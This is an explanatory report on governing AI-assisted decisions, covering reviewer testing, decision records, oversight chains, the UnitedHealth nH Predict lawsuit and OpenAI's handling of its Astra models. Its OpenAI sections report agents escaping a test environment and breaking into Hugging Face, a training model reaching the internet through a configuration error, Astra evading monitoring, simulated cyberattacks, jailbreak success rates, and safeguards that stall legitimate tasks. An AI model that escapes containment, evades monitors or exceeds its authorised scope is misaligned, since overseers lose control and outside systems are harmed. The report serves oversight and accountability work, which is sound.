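The interval of 46% to 72% assumes that each planted error is an independent test. If five officers see ten each, and two of them hardly check anything, the misses will cluster. With enough clustering, 50 planted errors might give the lender only as much information as 26 independent ones, and the interval would widen to about 41% to 76%. *We Fixed the Scorer First, and Cluster Correction Killed Our Own Planted-Defect* (2026), a study of AI code review, does not treat its interval as an upper limit on the error rate until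 it allows for this kind of clustering. The lender should review each officer's results separately, mainly to find out who needs more time or training.

### Ways of arranging the review

Having officers decide before they see the AI's recommendation has the best experimental support. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research in which asking people to decide first reduced over-reliance on AI. Doing this for every file would cancel the system's $10,000 weekly saving. Doing it for 40 random files a week would cost $1,000, show how often a recommendation changes an officer's mind for the worse, and keep officers in practice.

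**A second reviewer.** If two officers each caught 60% of errors independently, together they would catch 84%. In practice, they tend to miss the same ones. Suppose half of the errors are easy and half are hard, and each officer catches 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones. One officer still catches 60% overall, but two catch only 75%. According to the study of labelling, extra reviewers who see the same rare errors in the same setting can also develop the same habit of saying that nothing is wrong. Each reviewer may also leave the checking to the other, a risk Gaube and colleagues noticed when they applied their framework to a hiring system with two overseers.

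**Reviewing only uncertain cases** saves time if the system's confidence scores show where it is likely to be wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's cases and 29.6% of the other's. At the lender, that difference would cost about $1,700 a week at 45 minutes per review, so a buyer should test a system's confidence scores as well as its accuracy. Research on credit decisions by HIIG, a German institute, also finds human judgement most valuable in ambiguous cases. However, nobody reviews the mistakes the system makes with high confidence. The unreviewed decisions would also be fully automated, making them subject to rules such as Article 22.

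The lender already plans to re-review 100 randomly chosen files in depth each week, a quarter of the total. If staff finish before the answers go out, they can also correct any errors they find. Officers who know that any file may be checked have more reason to be careful, though how much more is uncertain.

If officers must explain only why they overrule a recommendation, agreeing is quicker. Asking for a reason either way removes that difference and, at two minutes a file, costs about $800 a week. The argument for doing this is about incentives, and the experiments above did not test it. Officers could also paste the same reason into every file, so the form should ask for one fact from the accounts that the AI output doesn't mention.

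The table compares these designs for 400 files a week, eight of which have seriously wrong recommendations. It assumes that a 20-minute review catches 60% of errors. For uncertain cases, it also assumes that the system marks 30% of files as uncertain, that these files contain 70% of the errors, and that a 45-minute review catches 80% of the errors in them.

| Design | Change in weekly officer cost | Serious errors that still get through |
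|---|---|---|
| One 20-minute review of every file | None | 3.2 |
| A second 20-minute review of every file | $8,000 more | 2.0 |
| A 45-minute review of uncertain files only | $2,600 less | 3.5 |
| Deep checks of 100 random files before answers go out | $4,500 more | 2.4 at best |
| Deciding first on every file | $10,000 more | Unknown |
| Reasons for every decision | $800 more | Unknown |

Another option is to make checking quicker. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone, but can otherwise increase it. A paragraph about why a firm seems risky gives the officer little to check, but a link to the line in the accounts that shows falling revenue takes seconds to verify. The lender should ask for such links before it signs the contract.

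### The staffing conflict

The lender's savings come entirely from shorter reviews, and shorter reviews may catch fewer errors. An extra minute per file costs $400 a week. At a 2% error rate and $3,000 per error, each percentage point added to the catch rate saves $240 a week, so the extra minute pays for itself if it raises the catch rate by at least 1.7 points.

To justify its cost, a return to 45-minute reviews would have to raise the catch rate by 42 points, from 60% to 102%, which is impossible. Ten extra minutes would have to raise it by 17 points, to 77%, which is plausible, but the resulting 30-minute review is past the 25-minute break-even point. The lender could find that the extra review time is worth paying for but that the system is no longer worth buying once that time is included.

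Applicants bear part of the $3,000 loss, so a finance director who counts only the lender's share will undervalue each minute of review and cut review time too far.

In *Counting the Bandages*, the misled reviewer saved 21 minutes of checking per draft, but the errors it missed added an average of 135 minutes per draft later. The experiment's prompt set those times, so the ratio would differ elsewhere. The general danger is that the savings appear in one department's budget and the cost of the errors in another's.

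The expected savings may not appear. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients. In real-world pilots, clinicians had to edit nearly every draft and measured time savings were inconsistent, though many clinicians felt less burdened. The lender should therefore rely on timed reviews rather than officers' impressions.

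Some managers have started to argue that they can't afford human review. Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, told a conference on 21 October 2026 that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because, after cutbacks, "we just don't have the resources anymore" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, FedScoop).

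Rojas wants AI agents to have minimal privileges, and would let them run without a person only if the agency had a very good risk management framework, had analysed its networks and kept a buffer zone between its systems and the outside. These are sensible limits on what software can do to a network, but they would not reveal that a system had wrongly refused a farmer a loan. The federal memorandum still requires human oversight for high-impact uses unless an agency obtains a waiver.

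Officials from other agencies at the same event took different approaches. Ajay Phogat of Customs and Border Protection supported keeping people in the loop and said that someone who gives a gun to a child is still responsible for the consequences. The National Institutes of Health is building a common system to apply policies and data rules to its AI tools. The State Department teaches new foreign service officers which tools to use and how not to use them, while the National Nuclear Security Administration allows only specific models and monitors them continuously. Such controls can reduce the errors that reach a reviewer, but an agency still has to test how many of the remaining errors the reviewer catches.

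Keeping a reviewer in name only may be the worst response to a staff shortage, because the organisation pays for the review and gets little protection from it. Green told the Financial Times that tight schedules and heavy caseloads are among the reasons human oversight fails (summarised in Ford School, 2025). Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, criticises US policymakers for treating a human reviewer as the default safeguard without enough scrutiny.

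The lender could ease the conflict by dividing officers' time unevenly. Officers could spend 10 minutes on each of the 300 files where the system is most confident, and 50 minutes on each of the other 100. The total would still be 133 hours a week, and the less certain files would get more attention than any file gets today. Before relying on this, the lender should plant errors in both groups to test whether officers catch them, because 10 minutes may be too short to find a mistake in a file where the system is confident.

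## Recording who decided what, and on what evidence

Testing officers with planted errors can show, for example, that they catch 60% of the system's mistakes, but not why a particular firm was refused a loan. By the time the firm's owner complains, the officer may have left and the vendor may have replaced the model. Someone who wasn't involved should therefore be able to reconstruct the decision from the record alone.

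An organisation can test this cheaply. Every quarter, someone from another department picks ten closed files at random and answers three questions about each: what the system recommended, what the officer decided and why, and who had the authority to decide. If the tester can't answer one of them, the record is incomplete. At half an hour a file, this would cost the invented lender about $300 a quarter.

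### The record of a single case

Suppose that, while 10% of live files go through the system, it recommends refusing $80,000 to a laundry business, and the officer overrules it. The lender's record might look like this:

| Field | What a stranger needs it for | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Input | To see what the system had to work with | Application 4127; two years' accounts; 12 months' bank statements; copies attached |
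| Model and version | To find the tests that apply | Vendor's release 3.2; lender's settings, version 5 |
| Output | To read the recommendation word for word | Refuse. "Revenue fell 27%, from $640,000 to $468,000." |
| What the reviewer saw | To judge whether the officer could have noticed a mistake | Recommendation and reason, screen version 8; officer opened both sets of accounts |
| Action | To know what the lender did | Overruled; approved $80,000 |
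| Reason | To check the officer's judgement | "Latest accounts cover nine months, not twelve (page 2). Monthly revenue fell only 2.5%." |
| Time | To put events in order | 9 March 2027; opened 10:04, decided 10:35 |
| Name | To know who decided | J. Brandt, credit officer |
| Powers | To know what that person could have done | May overrule any recommendation and lend up to $100,000 alone; 20-minute target, set by the chief credit officer, excludes overruled files |
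| Added later | To learn whether the decision held up | 12 March: blind re-review also approves; second officer confirms a serious error in the recommendation |

The officer's reason gives a page number, so anyone can confirm it in a minute. If the officer had instead said "I know this trade and I disagree", that might also have been right, but a stranger couldn't have checked it.

The lender can use the entry to look for the same fault elsewhere. If the lender stores the start and end dates of all accounts as data, staff can list every refused applicant whose latest accounts cover less than a year. Akhtar and Freeman (2026), in *Contestable Agents for Data Governance*, say that without such a record, the correction tends to stay in an email or a ticket and the AI repeats the mistake. They propose a system for recording how people review AI-written descriptions of industrial data, in which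 an auditor could retrieve a decision's whole history with one query. Akhtar works for a database company, and their worked example on warranty claims uses synthetic data, so it doesn't show that such records improve decisions.

Files where the officer agrees with the system need the same fields. As Akhtar and Freeman point out, a one-click approval shows that a person approved but not what they checked. If the lender gives files less review time when the system is confident, it should also record the confidence cut-off it used. Akhtar and Freeman would store such a cut-off with every decision it affects and give it a named owner.

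The lender has to save the model's original output, because running the model again may not reproduce it. A language model can produce different outputs from the same input, and a vendor can retire the version that was used.

### The record of a gate

A gate's record covers fewer decisions but more people. It should contain:

- the version of the brief that the decider read, and what had changed since the last one
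- a copy of each piece of evidence, with its date and who produced it
- the pass conditions, the date someone set them, and the result for each
- the outcome, with an owner and a deadline for any condition still open
- every objection in the objector's own words, with the reply
- the decider's name, authority, signature and date

Earlier versions of a brief matter as much as the final one. In the Robodebt case, the February and March 2015 versions both survived, so readers can tell that a legal warning disappeared between them. The organisation should also keep records of refused and withdrawn proposals, because an auditor needs them to judge the review gate.

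### Drawing the oversight chain

An organisation can draw an oversight chain by listing every duty that follows from one recommendation, from checking it to answering for it before the board. It then gives each duty to one named person, so that nobody can leave it to somebody else.

The invented lender's chain would use job titles in its policy and actual names in its record:

| Duty | Holder | Deputy | Powers | Passes a problem on |
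|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide each file | Credit officer | Another officer | Overrule any recommendation | Same day, to the duty manager |
| Run the daily queue | Duty manager | Senior credit officer | Suspend the system for one working day | At once, to the head of compliance |
| Count the errors | Head of internal audit | Audit manager | Read every record but change none | Same day, to the head of compliance and the risk committee |
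| Halt the system | Head of compliance | A named colleague | Halt alone | Same day, to the risk committee |
| Accept the risk | Chief credit officer | Chief executive | Sign or refuse the brief | Within two working days, to the risk committee |
| Call the risk committee to change thresholds or approve a restart | Committee chair | Deputy chair | Summon the committee at short notice | Within five working days, to the full board |

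A deputy needs the same access rights as the person they replace, and the lender should check this while that person is on holiday. Anyone who gets no answer within the time limit should go to the next person up. Officers also need a way to reach internal audit directly, in case their own manager is the problem.

The time limits add up. A chain of four steps, each allowing three working days, looks prompt at every step but can take 12 working days to reach someone who can halt the system. At 80 applications a day, the system would handle another 960 in that time. The lender avoids this delay by letting the duty manager suspend the system first and explain afterwards.

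A senior committee may know little about what happens at the levels below it. Lowenstein Sandler's *Project Zero for AI Governance* argues that a committee reviewing a quarterly list of AI systems governs a document rather than the systems. The firm advises clients on AI governance, so it has an interest in the problem. But the lender can test the point by sending its risk committee five complete case records with each summary.

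Part of the chain lies outside the organisation. Lowenstein Sandler suggests asking how a company would know if its vendor updated the model tonight. The lender's contract should require the vendor to supply:

- a version number with every recommendation, and notice before any change
- logs of what the system received and returned, in a format the lender can read without the vendor's software
- a named contact who must reply within one working day
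- the same logs after the contract ends, and help if a court or regulator asks questions

### The moral crumple zone

A name in a record can also make it easier to blame the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this the "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper of that name. The term refers to the front of a car, which crumples to protect the driver. In a highly automated system, the nearest human can take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the system and the people who designed it.

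One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light on the control panel showed only whether the system had signalled the valve to close. The operators believed the valve had closed and cut back the emergency water supply. A presidential commission found that their actions had turned a small fault into a serious accident, although it also criticised their training and the control room's design. A record containing only their names and actions would have left out the misleading light.

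The lender's credit officers are in a similar position. If a loan goes bad, the file has the approving officer's name but not the names of the people who chose the system and set the 20-minute target. The "powers" and "what the reviewer saw" fields guard against this by recording what the officer could have done differently. An officer who had the accounts and enough time to read them is responsible for never opening them. If the queue allowed eight minutes a file, whoever set the workload is mainly responsible.

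The record should include the rules for officers' bonuses. If officers may overrule any recommendation but lose their bonuses for doing so, they don't have that power in practice.

### A lawsuit about who decided

The main question in a US lawsuit over refused health cover is who really made the decision. In November 2023, patients and families sued UnitedHealth Group, a large insurer, over nH Predict, a program from its subsidiary naviHealth that estimates how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, a newsletter article critical of insurers, describes the case of Gene Lokken, who was 91 when he fractured his leg and ankle. The insurer covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

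The plaintiffs allege that the company used nH Predict in place of doctors. UnitedHealthcare, its insurance business, says that only medical directors make coverage decisions, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025). In February 2025 a judge ruled that federal law pre-empted most of the claims but let two contract claims proceed. According to the insurance documents, clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions, so the plaintiffs need evidence of who made them.

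In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) settled which records the company must hand over. Of the seven categories the plaintiffs requested, the court granted in full only the one on oversight, which covers the internal AI Review Board's documents about nH Predict and the names of the board's members. The company must also produce documents on how the program works, whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions, and what savings the company expected on this kind of care. It does not have to produce the source code or the underlying data.

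The company had objected to producing anything from before July 2019, when it says it began using nH Predict. The court ordered it to produce documents on its policies and training going back to January 2017, because a change in practice could be evidence. The lender should therefore keep records of how its officers made decisions before they began using the system.

The company had also identified only the medical directors who reviewed the named plaintiffs' claims, and warned that a full list of those involved would include thousands of people. The court called the short list insufficient. If every case record names the people involved, a single query can produce the full list.

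The order also covers performance reviews, pay and discipline for staff who recommend care. InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* repeats a claim by the news site STAT that managers set staff a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length the program projected. If that is true, a medical director's signature on a refusal would be weak evidence of what determined how long the stay lasted.

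The case is also known for a supposed 90% error rate. As HEALTH CARE un-covered explains, this figure comes from the complaint and is the share of appealed refusals that were reversed. The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Those patients may have had unusually strong cases, so their reversal rate is not a reliable estimate for the other refusals. A blind re-review of a random sample of refusals would have produced a usable error rate.

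No court has yet decided whether the company broke its contracts. On 1 September 2026, a magistrate judge let the company add the filed-rate doctrine to its answer as a defence, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026). The doctrine limits lawsuits over prices that companies have filed with a regulator. It matters here because the plaintiffs want compensation for premiums they say were too high. They had objected that the company had known about this defence for more than two years, according to the Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026).

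UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed three days after the hearing, denies nearly all the allegations. It also notes that the court has not certified the case as a class action. Certification would let the plaintiffs sue on behalf of other members. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives them until 31 December 2026 to request it and sets the trial-ready date at around 6 December 2027. Both dates may be postponed, because in September the magistrate judge asked the parties to propose new deadlines.

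### Keeping the record intact

A record is weak evidence if the people it describes can rewrite it. The usual protection is an append-only log, in which staff can add entries but never change or delete them. To correct a mistake, they add a new entry that refers to the old one.

Software can make tampering visible with a hash, a short code computed from a document's contents. If anyone changes a single character, the code no longer matches. Each entry can include the hash of the one before, so anyone who alters an old entry has to recompute every later hash to hide the change. An administrator who controls the whole log could do that, so the lender should send the latest hash each day to somebody outside the company, such as its external auditor.

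Each case record needs a fixed copy of the evidence, because a link to an applicant's current accounts will show a later reader whatever is there now, which may differ from what the officer saw. For documents that many decisions share, such as the brief, the thresholds and the screen layout, the lender saves space by using version control to store each version once. Each case record then gives the number of the version in use.

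Access rights should depend on oversight roles. Officers can add to their own files, internal audit can read everything, and the project's sponsor can't edit anything. The log should also record who has read each file, since the files contain firms' finances.

The law may require the lender to delete personal data, but entries in an append-only log can't be deleted. The lender can therefore put only a random file number, the versions and the hashes in the log, and keep the applicant's documents and the officer's reasons in a separate store. Staff can then delete the personal material on schedule without breaking the chain.

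### How long to keep it

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. Under Article 26(6), deployers must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Financial institutions regulated under EU financial services law keep the logs with the other records required by that law. These duties start with the Act's other high-risk rules, which apply from December 2027 to systems used for the purposes the Act lists as high-risk.

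The Act specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, where the log must identify the people who verified a match. A lending system could probably comply with Article 12 even if its log omitted the officer's name and reason. Article 26(6) also does not require a lender to keep logs that only the vendor controls, so a lender with a poor vendor contract could comply and still be unable to explain a refusal.

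The invented lender needs to keep its records for longer than six months because it plans to compare defaults after 12 months with its re-reviewers' judgements. It could keep an approved file until the borrower has repaid and the deadline for legal claims has passed, and a refused file until the deadlines for complaints and legal claims have passed.

US federal agencies must also decide which uses of AI create a record at all. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* bases this on how an agency uses the material, for instance whether officials relied on it in a decision, shared it or put it into an agency system. Government Executive's *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records* (2026) dates the guidance to 21 August.

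Several common uses probably need no record:

- search results that nobody acts on
- meeting notes that an employee keeps only as a reminder
- logs of an employee's own queries, kept for convenience
- ordinary commercial software such as ChatGPT

A log of everything employees do with an AI tool is not automatically a federal record, but it becomes one if the agency captures part of it to investigate somebody. Agencies can destroy "transitory" AI records, which they need for less than 180 days and not for legal or financial obligations, once they no longer need them. They can destroy "intermediary" records, which staff use to create a later record, as soon as the later record exists.

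These exemptions keep the volume manageable. Will (2026) reports in *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* that an official put the number of users under the government's AI purchasing deals at over 3.4 million in May. But the exemptions suit low-stakes work better than decisions about people. For example, an official might ask a chatbot whether an applicant seems eligible, read the answer and write a refusal in their own words. If the official relied on the answer, it is probably a record, but without a saved copy nobody can show that they did. A safer rule for a governance pack is to save every query about a specific case. The pack should also include the AI's draft of a brief, which may be needed later to trace a faulty passage.

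### Objections to keeping records

People who know that an investigator may read a record will write it to protect themselves. Officers can paste in safe phrases, and managers can move frank discussions to the telephone. The lender can reduce this by having software log the documents an officer opened and the time spent, and by requiring officers to record their reasons before anyone knows how the loan turned out. Internal audit can then compare a sample of those reasons with the accounts. These measures can't recover a conversation that nobody wrote down, so objectors should be able to add their own entries to a gate record.

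Lawyers may reasonably worry more about court, where an opponent can use a recorded objection that the decision owner ignored. But an organisation that keeps no decision record may still have to hand over its other documents. In a similar case over Cigna's claims process, the insurer had produced nearly 2.1 million pages by August 2026, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026). An organisation that can show who decided and how it answered each objection at least has a defence to offer. It should keep confidential legal advice in a restricted folder and stop routine deletion once a lawsuit seems likely.

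Staff should also be careful about discussing a dispute with a chatbot. The National Law Review's *Court Allows Discovery Into Insurer’s Use of AI to Deny Claims* (2026) reports that a New York federal court ruled that a user's AI chats were not privileged, partly because the terms of use let the developer share them with others. The National Archives' exemptions don't protect such chats, since its guidance does not cover what parties must disclose in lawsuits.

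Long retention also puts applicants' privacy at risk, and the GDPR allows organisations to keep personal data only as long as they need it. The lender can keep briefs, gate approvals, test results and bonus rules for many years, because they contain little about applicants. Much of what the Minnesota court ordered UnitedHealth to produce was this kind of record. Case files contain a great deal about applicants, so they should have a deletion date from the start.

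The remaining objection is that records take time. Software can fill in every field of the lender's case record when the officer decides, except the action and the reason. Written reasons for every file would cost $800 a week, or $60,000 over the 75 weeks, which is 40% of the surplus in the original business case. A cheaper compromise is to require full reasons for every overruled file and for a random quarter of the rest, so that agreeing doesn't always save time. The software should show which files it has picked only after the officer has decided.

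## Judging whether a pack works, with two AI laboratories as cases

Documents are the easiest part of a governance pack to produce, and an organisation can fill in all of them without ever using the pack. An auditor, regulator or journalist should therefore ask for evidence that exists only if people have used it, such as a refused proposal, a threshold set before the result, or the log of a halt.

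*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that every answer about the control of AI should include an identifiable decision owner, a date, a number that somebody else can measure, and a stop that people have used or tested under independent observation. Under this test, an honest statement that nobody has stopped anything yet is acceptable, and better than a description of a process. The argument is based on fifty older mechanisms, such as football referees and automatic trading halts on stock exchanges, not on trials with AI. The ten questions below extend the test to each part of a pack.

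| Question | Evidence to ask for | What a good answer shows | How someone can fake it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Who accepted the risk, and could they have refused? | The signed decision and the signer's written powers | One person answers for the outcome | Name somebody who had no real choice |
| 2. Has a gate ever refused? | Refused and withdrawn proposals, with dates | Approval isn't automatic | Submit a proposal that nobody wanted |
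| 3. Are the thresholds older than the results? | A dated copy held outside the organisation | The result could have gone against the proposer | Backdate the file, or write a threshold too vague to fail |
| 4. Who changed a threshold, and what did they know then? | Every version, with the latest measurements at each change | The change had a reason other than a bad result | Keep the number and redefine what it counts |
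| 5. Who produced the figures? | Raw data that an outsider can recount | The figures don't depend on the project team | Choose a favourable sample or test |
| 6. Has anyone used or rehearsed the halt? | A timed log of an unannounced drill | Staff can stop the system in time | Announce the drill beforehand |
| 7. What share of planted errors do reviewers catch? | Catches, misses and wrong rejections | Review removes mistakes | Plant obvious errors |
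| 8. Can a stranger reconstruct five random decisions? | A complete list to draw from | Ordinary cases have records | Leave awkward cases off the list |
| 9. What happened to the last serious objection? | The objection and the reply, both dated | Dissent could have changed the decision | Log the dissent after deciding |
| 10. What can an outside checker do on disagreeing? | The contract and any past disagreement | Somebody outside can force an answer | Limit what the checker sees |

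A refusal is stronger evidence if it hurt the organisation, for example by making it miss a launch. But Rosenbacke and colleagues consider the number of decisions changed after a challenge more informative than the number stopped, because a good challenge often changes a proposal before anyone has to stop it. An outsider can check that number by comparing the first and final versions of a few briefs.

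The best evidence for thresholds is a copy that the organisation can't alter. If the invented lender emails its signed kill metrics to its external auditor before the first live file, nobody can quietly change them later.

Checking the records of five random decisions will show if most records are missing, but may not reveal gaps in the records that exist. If half the records are incomplete, all five will pass only about 3% of the time. If a fifth are incomplete, all five will pass 33% of the time. If a tenth are incomplete, an outsider needs to check 29 files for a 95% chance of finding at least one gap, which takes about 15 hours at half an hour each. Comparing the lender's list of decisions with its payments and refusal letters would show whether the list is complete, and asking for the files on the same day leaves the lender little time to fill in blanks.

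The outsider should mark each answer as shown, claimed or missing, and start with whatever is missing. This is more useful than averaging the answers, because an organisation with perfect records and an untested halt may still be unable to stop.

### The rules OpenAI had before August 2026

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, wrote rules for its most dangerous models before it had any. Its voluntary *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) sets two levels of capability, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to speed up AI research. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

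In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on protected targets when given only a broad goal.

This definition does well on the question about dates. OpenAI published it almost 16 months before *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced, on 7 August 2026, that the company could not rule out that its coming model, Astra, had reached the Critical level. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that it had. Both posts use the 2025 definition, and applying it delayed a product the company wanted to sell.

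OpenAI had fixed much less about the safeguards. The framework requires them to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm but gives no figure. *Path to Astra* reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of cyber "jailbreaks", attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden help. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. Despite this large improvement, about one request in twelve still got past the model, and only the other layers of protection could stop it.

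The 91.5% result is a pass only if it meets the threshold OpenAI set beforehand. Under the framework, staff are supposed to set an efficacy threshold for each safeguard, so one should exist, but *Path to Astra* doesn't give it. An outsider should ask for the threshold and the date it was set. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on an online forum, raised a similar objection to the 2025 text, arguing that it generally sets no level of assurance for safeguards and so isn't much of a commitment.

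The framework is clearer about who decides. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and accepts the remaining risk. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of an internal Safety Advisory Group, which makes recommendations but can't block a decision. A board committee can review decisions and require reports, but only the full board can reverse a decision. The power to refuse therefore lies with the chief executive, who also answers for the company's growth, and above that with the board.

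*Path to Astra* uses "we" throughout and doesn't say who accepted the risk, what the advisory group recommended, or whether anyone objected. OpenAI may well have this on file, since the framework requires it to document the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary. An outsider with only the public documents can reconstruct when OpenAI decided and much of its evidence, but not who, if anyone, argued against the release.

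### Pausing and releasing Astra

In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. In response, OpenAI stopped some work at once. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) on OpenAI's latest models intended for release. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

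The 7 August finding led to a narrower pause. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. In practice, OpenAI announced stricter security controls and paused only the Astra work that did not yet meet them.

The framework's wording allows this, because the duty to halt development ends once OpenAI has specified a Critical standard. But in 2025 the company had said it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, and on 18 August it was still promising to do so. It therefore wrote the conditions for continuing development when it already had a model to develop further, which is when an organisation is most tempted to make them lenient. The timing doesn't prove that they were lenient, and OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring alone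 used about 20% as much computing power as what it monitored.

OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, four days before it announced that Astra was Critical. It said it restarted the run because new safety and security requirements were in place. Here the outsider would ask for the list of requirements, the test result for each, and the signature.

Astra became available from 3 September, but only a small group of testers initially got its advanced cybersecurity capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) noted that the safeguards could mistakenly slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security.

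OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra, includes evidence against the company's own product. OpenAI was less able to spot misbehaviour by reading Astra's written reasoning than by reading GPT-5.6 Sol's, and Astra could sometimes evade monitoring when researchers instructed it to. An organisation that publishes such results deserves more trust on question 5 than one that publishes only successes.

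Outside tests of Astra gave more cause for concern than OpenAI's own. OpenAI had placed decoy targets in very hard hacking tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol went after the decoys in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. On 28 September, the UK government's AI Security Institute published tests in which Astra spontaneously carried out simulated cyberattacks significantly more often than its two predecessors, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Cancels Release Of Newest Model Due To Safety Concerns* (2026). The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that Astra carried out one kind of attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

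OpenAI's cyber safeguards were inactive in both sets of tests, so they don't explain the difference. The tasks differed, and both results may be correct. A decision owner who saw only the decoy test would still have been far too optimistic. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes evaluations by the institute and by Apollo Research, another outside tester, so OpenAI didn't rely only on its own staff. An outsider should ask which outside results the chief executive had seen by 3 September.

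### The model OpenAI held back

OpenAI's best answer to the question about refusals is GPT-6.1 Astra. On 28 September the company confirmed that it would not release the model. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for how it told users about its work. Jain described a trade-off between staying in scope and "laziness", meaning giving up when a task gets difficult. GPT-6.1 gave up less than earlier models.

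The refusal was expensive and came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, so it is unlikely to have been staged. But Jain gave no figure for the bar, so outsiders can't tell whether the model failed a test OpenAI had set in advance or managers looked at the results during a bad month and decided to wait. Either decision would be defensible, but outsiders could infer much about the next model only if OpenAI had set the bar in advance.

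The decision also became public through The Wall Street Journal. If OpenAI has held back other models without anyone reporting it, an outsider can't count them.

Seven weeks later OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers the next version. The outsider should compare GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 on the same tests, against the standard that GPT-6.1 failed to meet. If OpenAI changed that standard between versions, it should have recorded why.

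| OpenAI's decision | Fixed in advance | Decided at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Calling Astra Critical | The definition | How to weigh test scores against expert opinion |
| Pausing Astra work in August | A duty to halt until a Critical standard exists | The standard, the scope of the pause and the restart |
| Releasing Astra | A duty to minimise severe risk "sufficiently" | What was sufficient, and who got the cyber capabilities |
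| Holding back GPT-6.1 | A bar, but no public figure | How near a miss OpenAI would accept |
| Pausing again in September | A 30-minute rule for alerts | How much other training to stop, and when to restart |

### Whether OpenAI's halt works

The 30-minute rule is the closest thing to a kill metric in these documents because it sets a time limit and makes stopping the default. Under the August post, the monitoring system pages the safety, security and research teams if it finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.

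The rule was tested within weeks, when a model in training used a configuration error to reach the internet in September. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports OpenAI's account that monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. This is much better evidence than a policy alone, because OpenAI had published the rule before the incident. However, the figures come from OpenAI, and outsiders most need to know when the run stopped.

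OpenAI also replayed the July incident through its new monitors, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents' escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in at Hugging Face. A replay is a weaker test because the engineers already knew about this attack when they improved the monitors, and nobody had to decide under pressure whether to stop valuable work.

Drills would test whether a tired manager will halt an expensive run on an ambiguous alert. But the 2025 framework "deprioritized" safety drills in favour of constant attacks on the company's own safeguards, which test only whether those safeguards hold.

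The switch itself is probably fast enough. According to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, OpenAI can stop a model's output in research work within 35 seconds of an instruction. But someone has to recognise a problem before giving that instruction. Rosenbacke and colleagues, drawing on a brief by a UN scientific panel, write that engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. In that case, people took about two months to understand enough for a 35-second switch to have been useful.

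After the September breach, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and resumed on 1 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that before training resumed, teams of AI agents tried to break out of the restricted environments and found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed.

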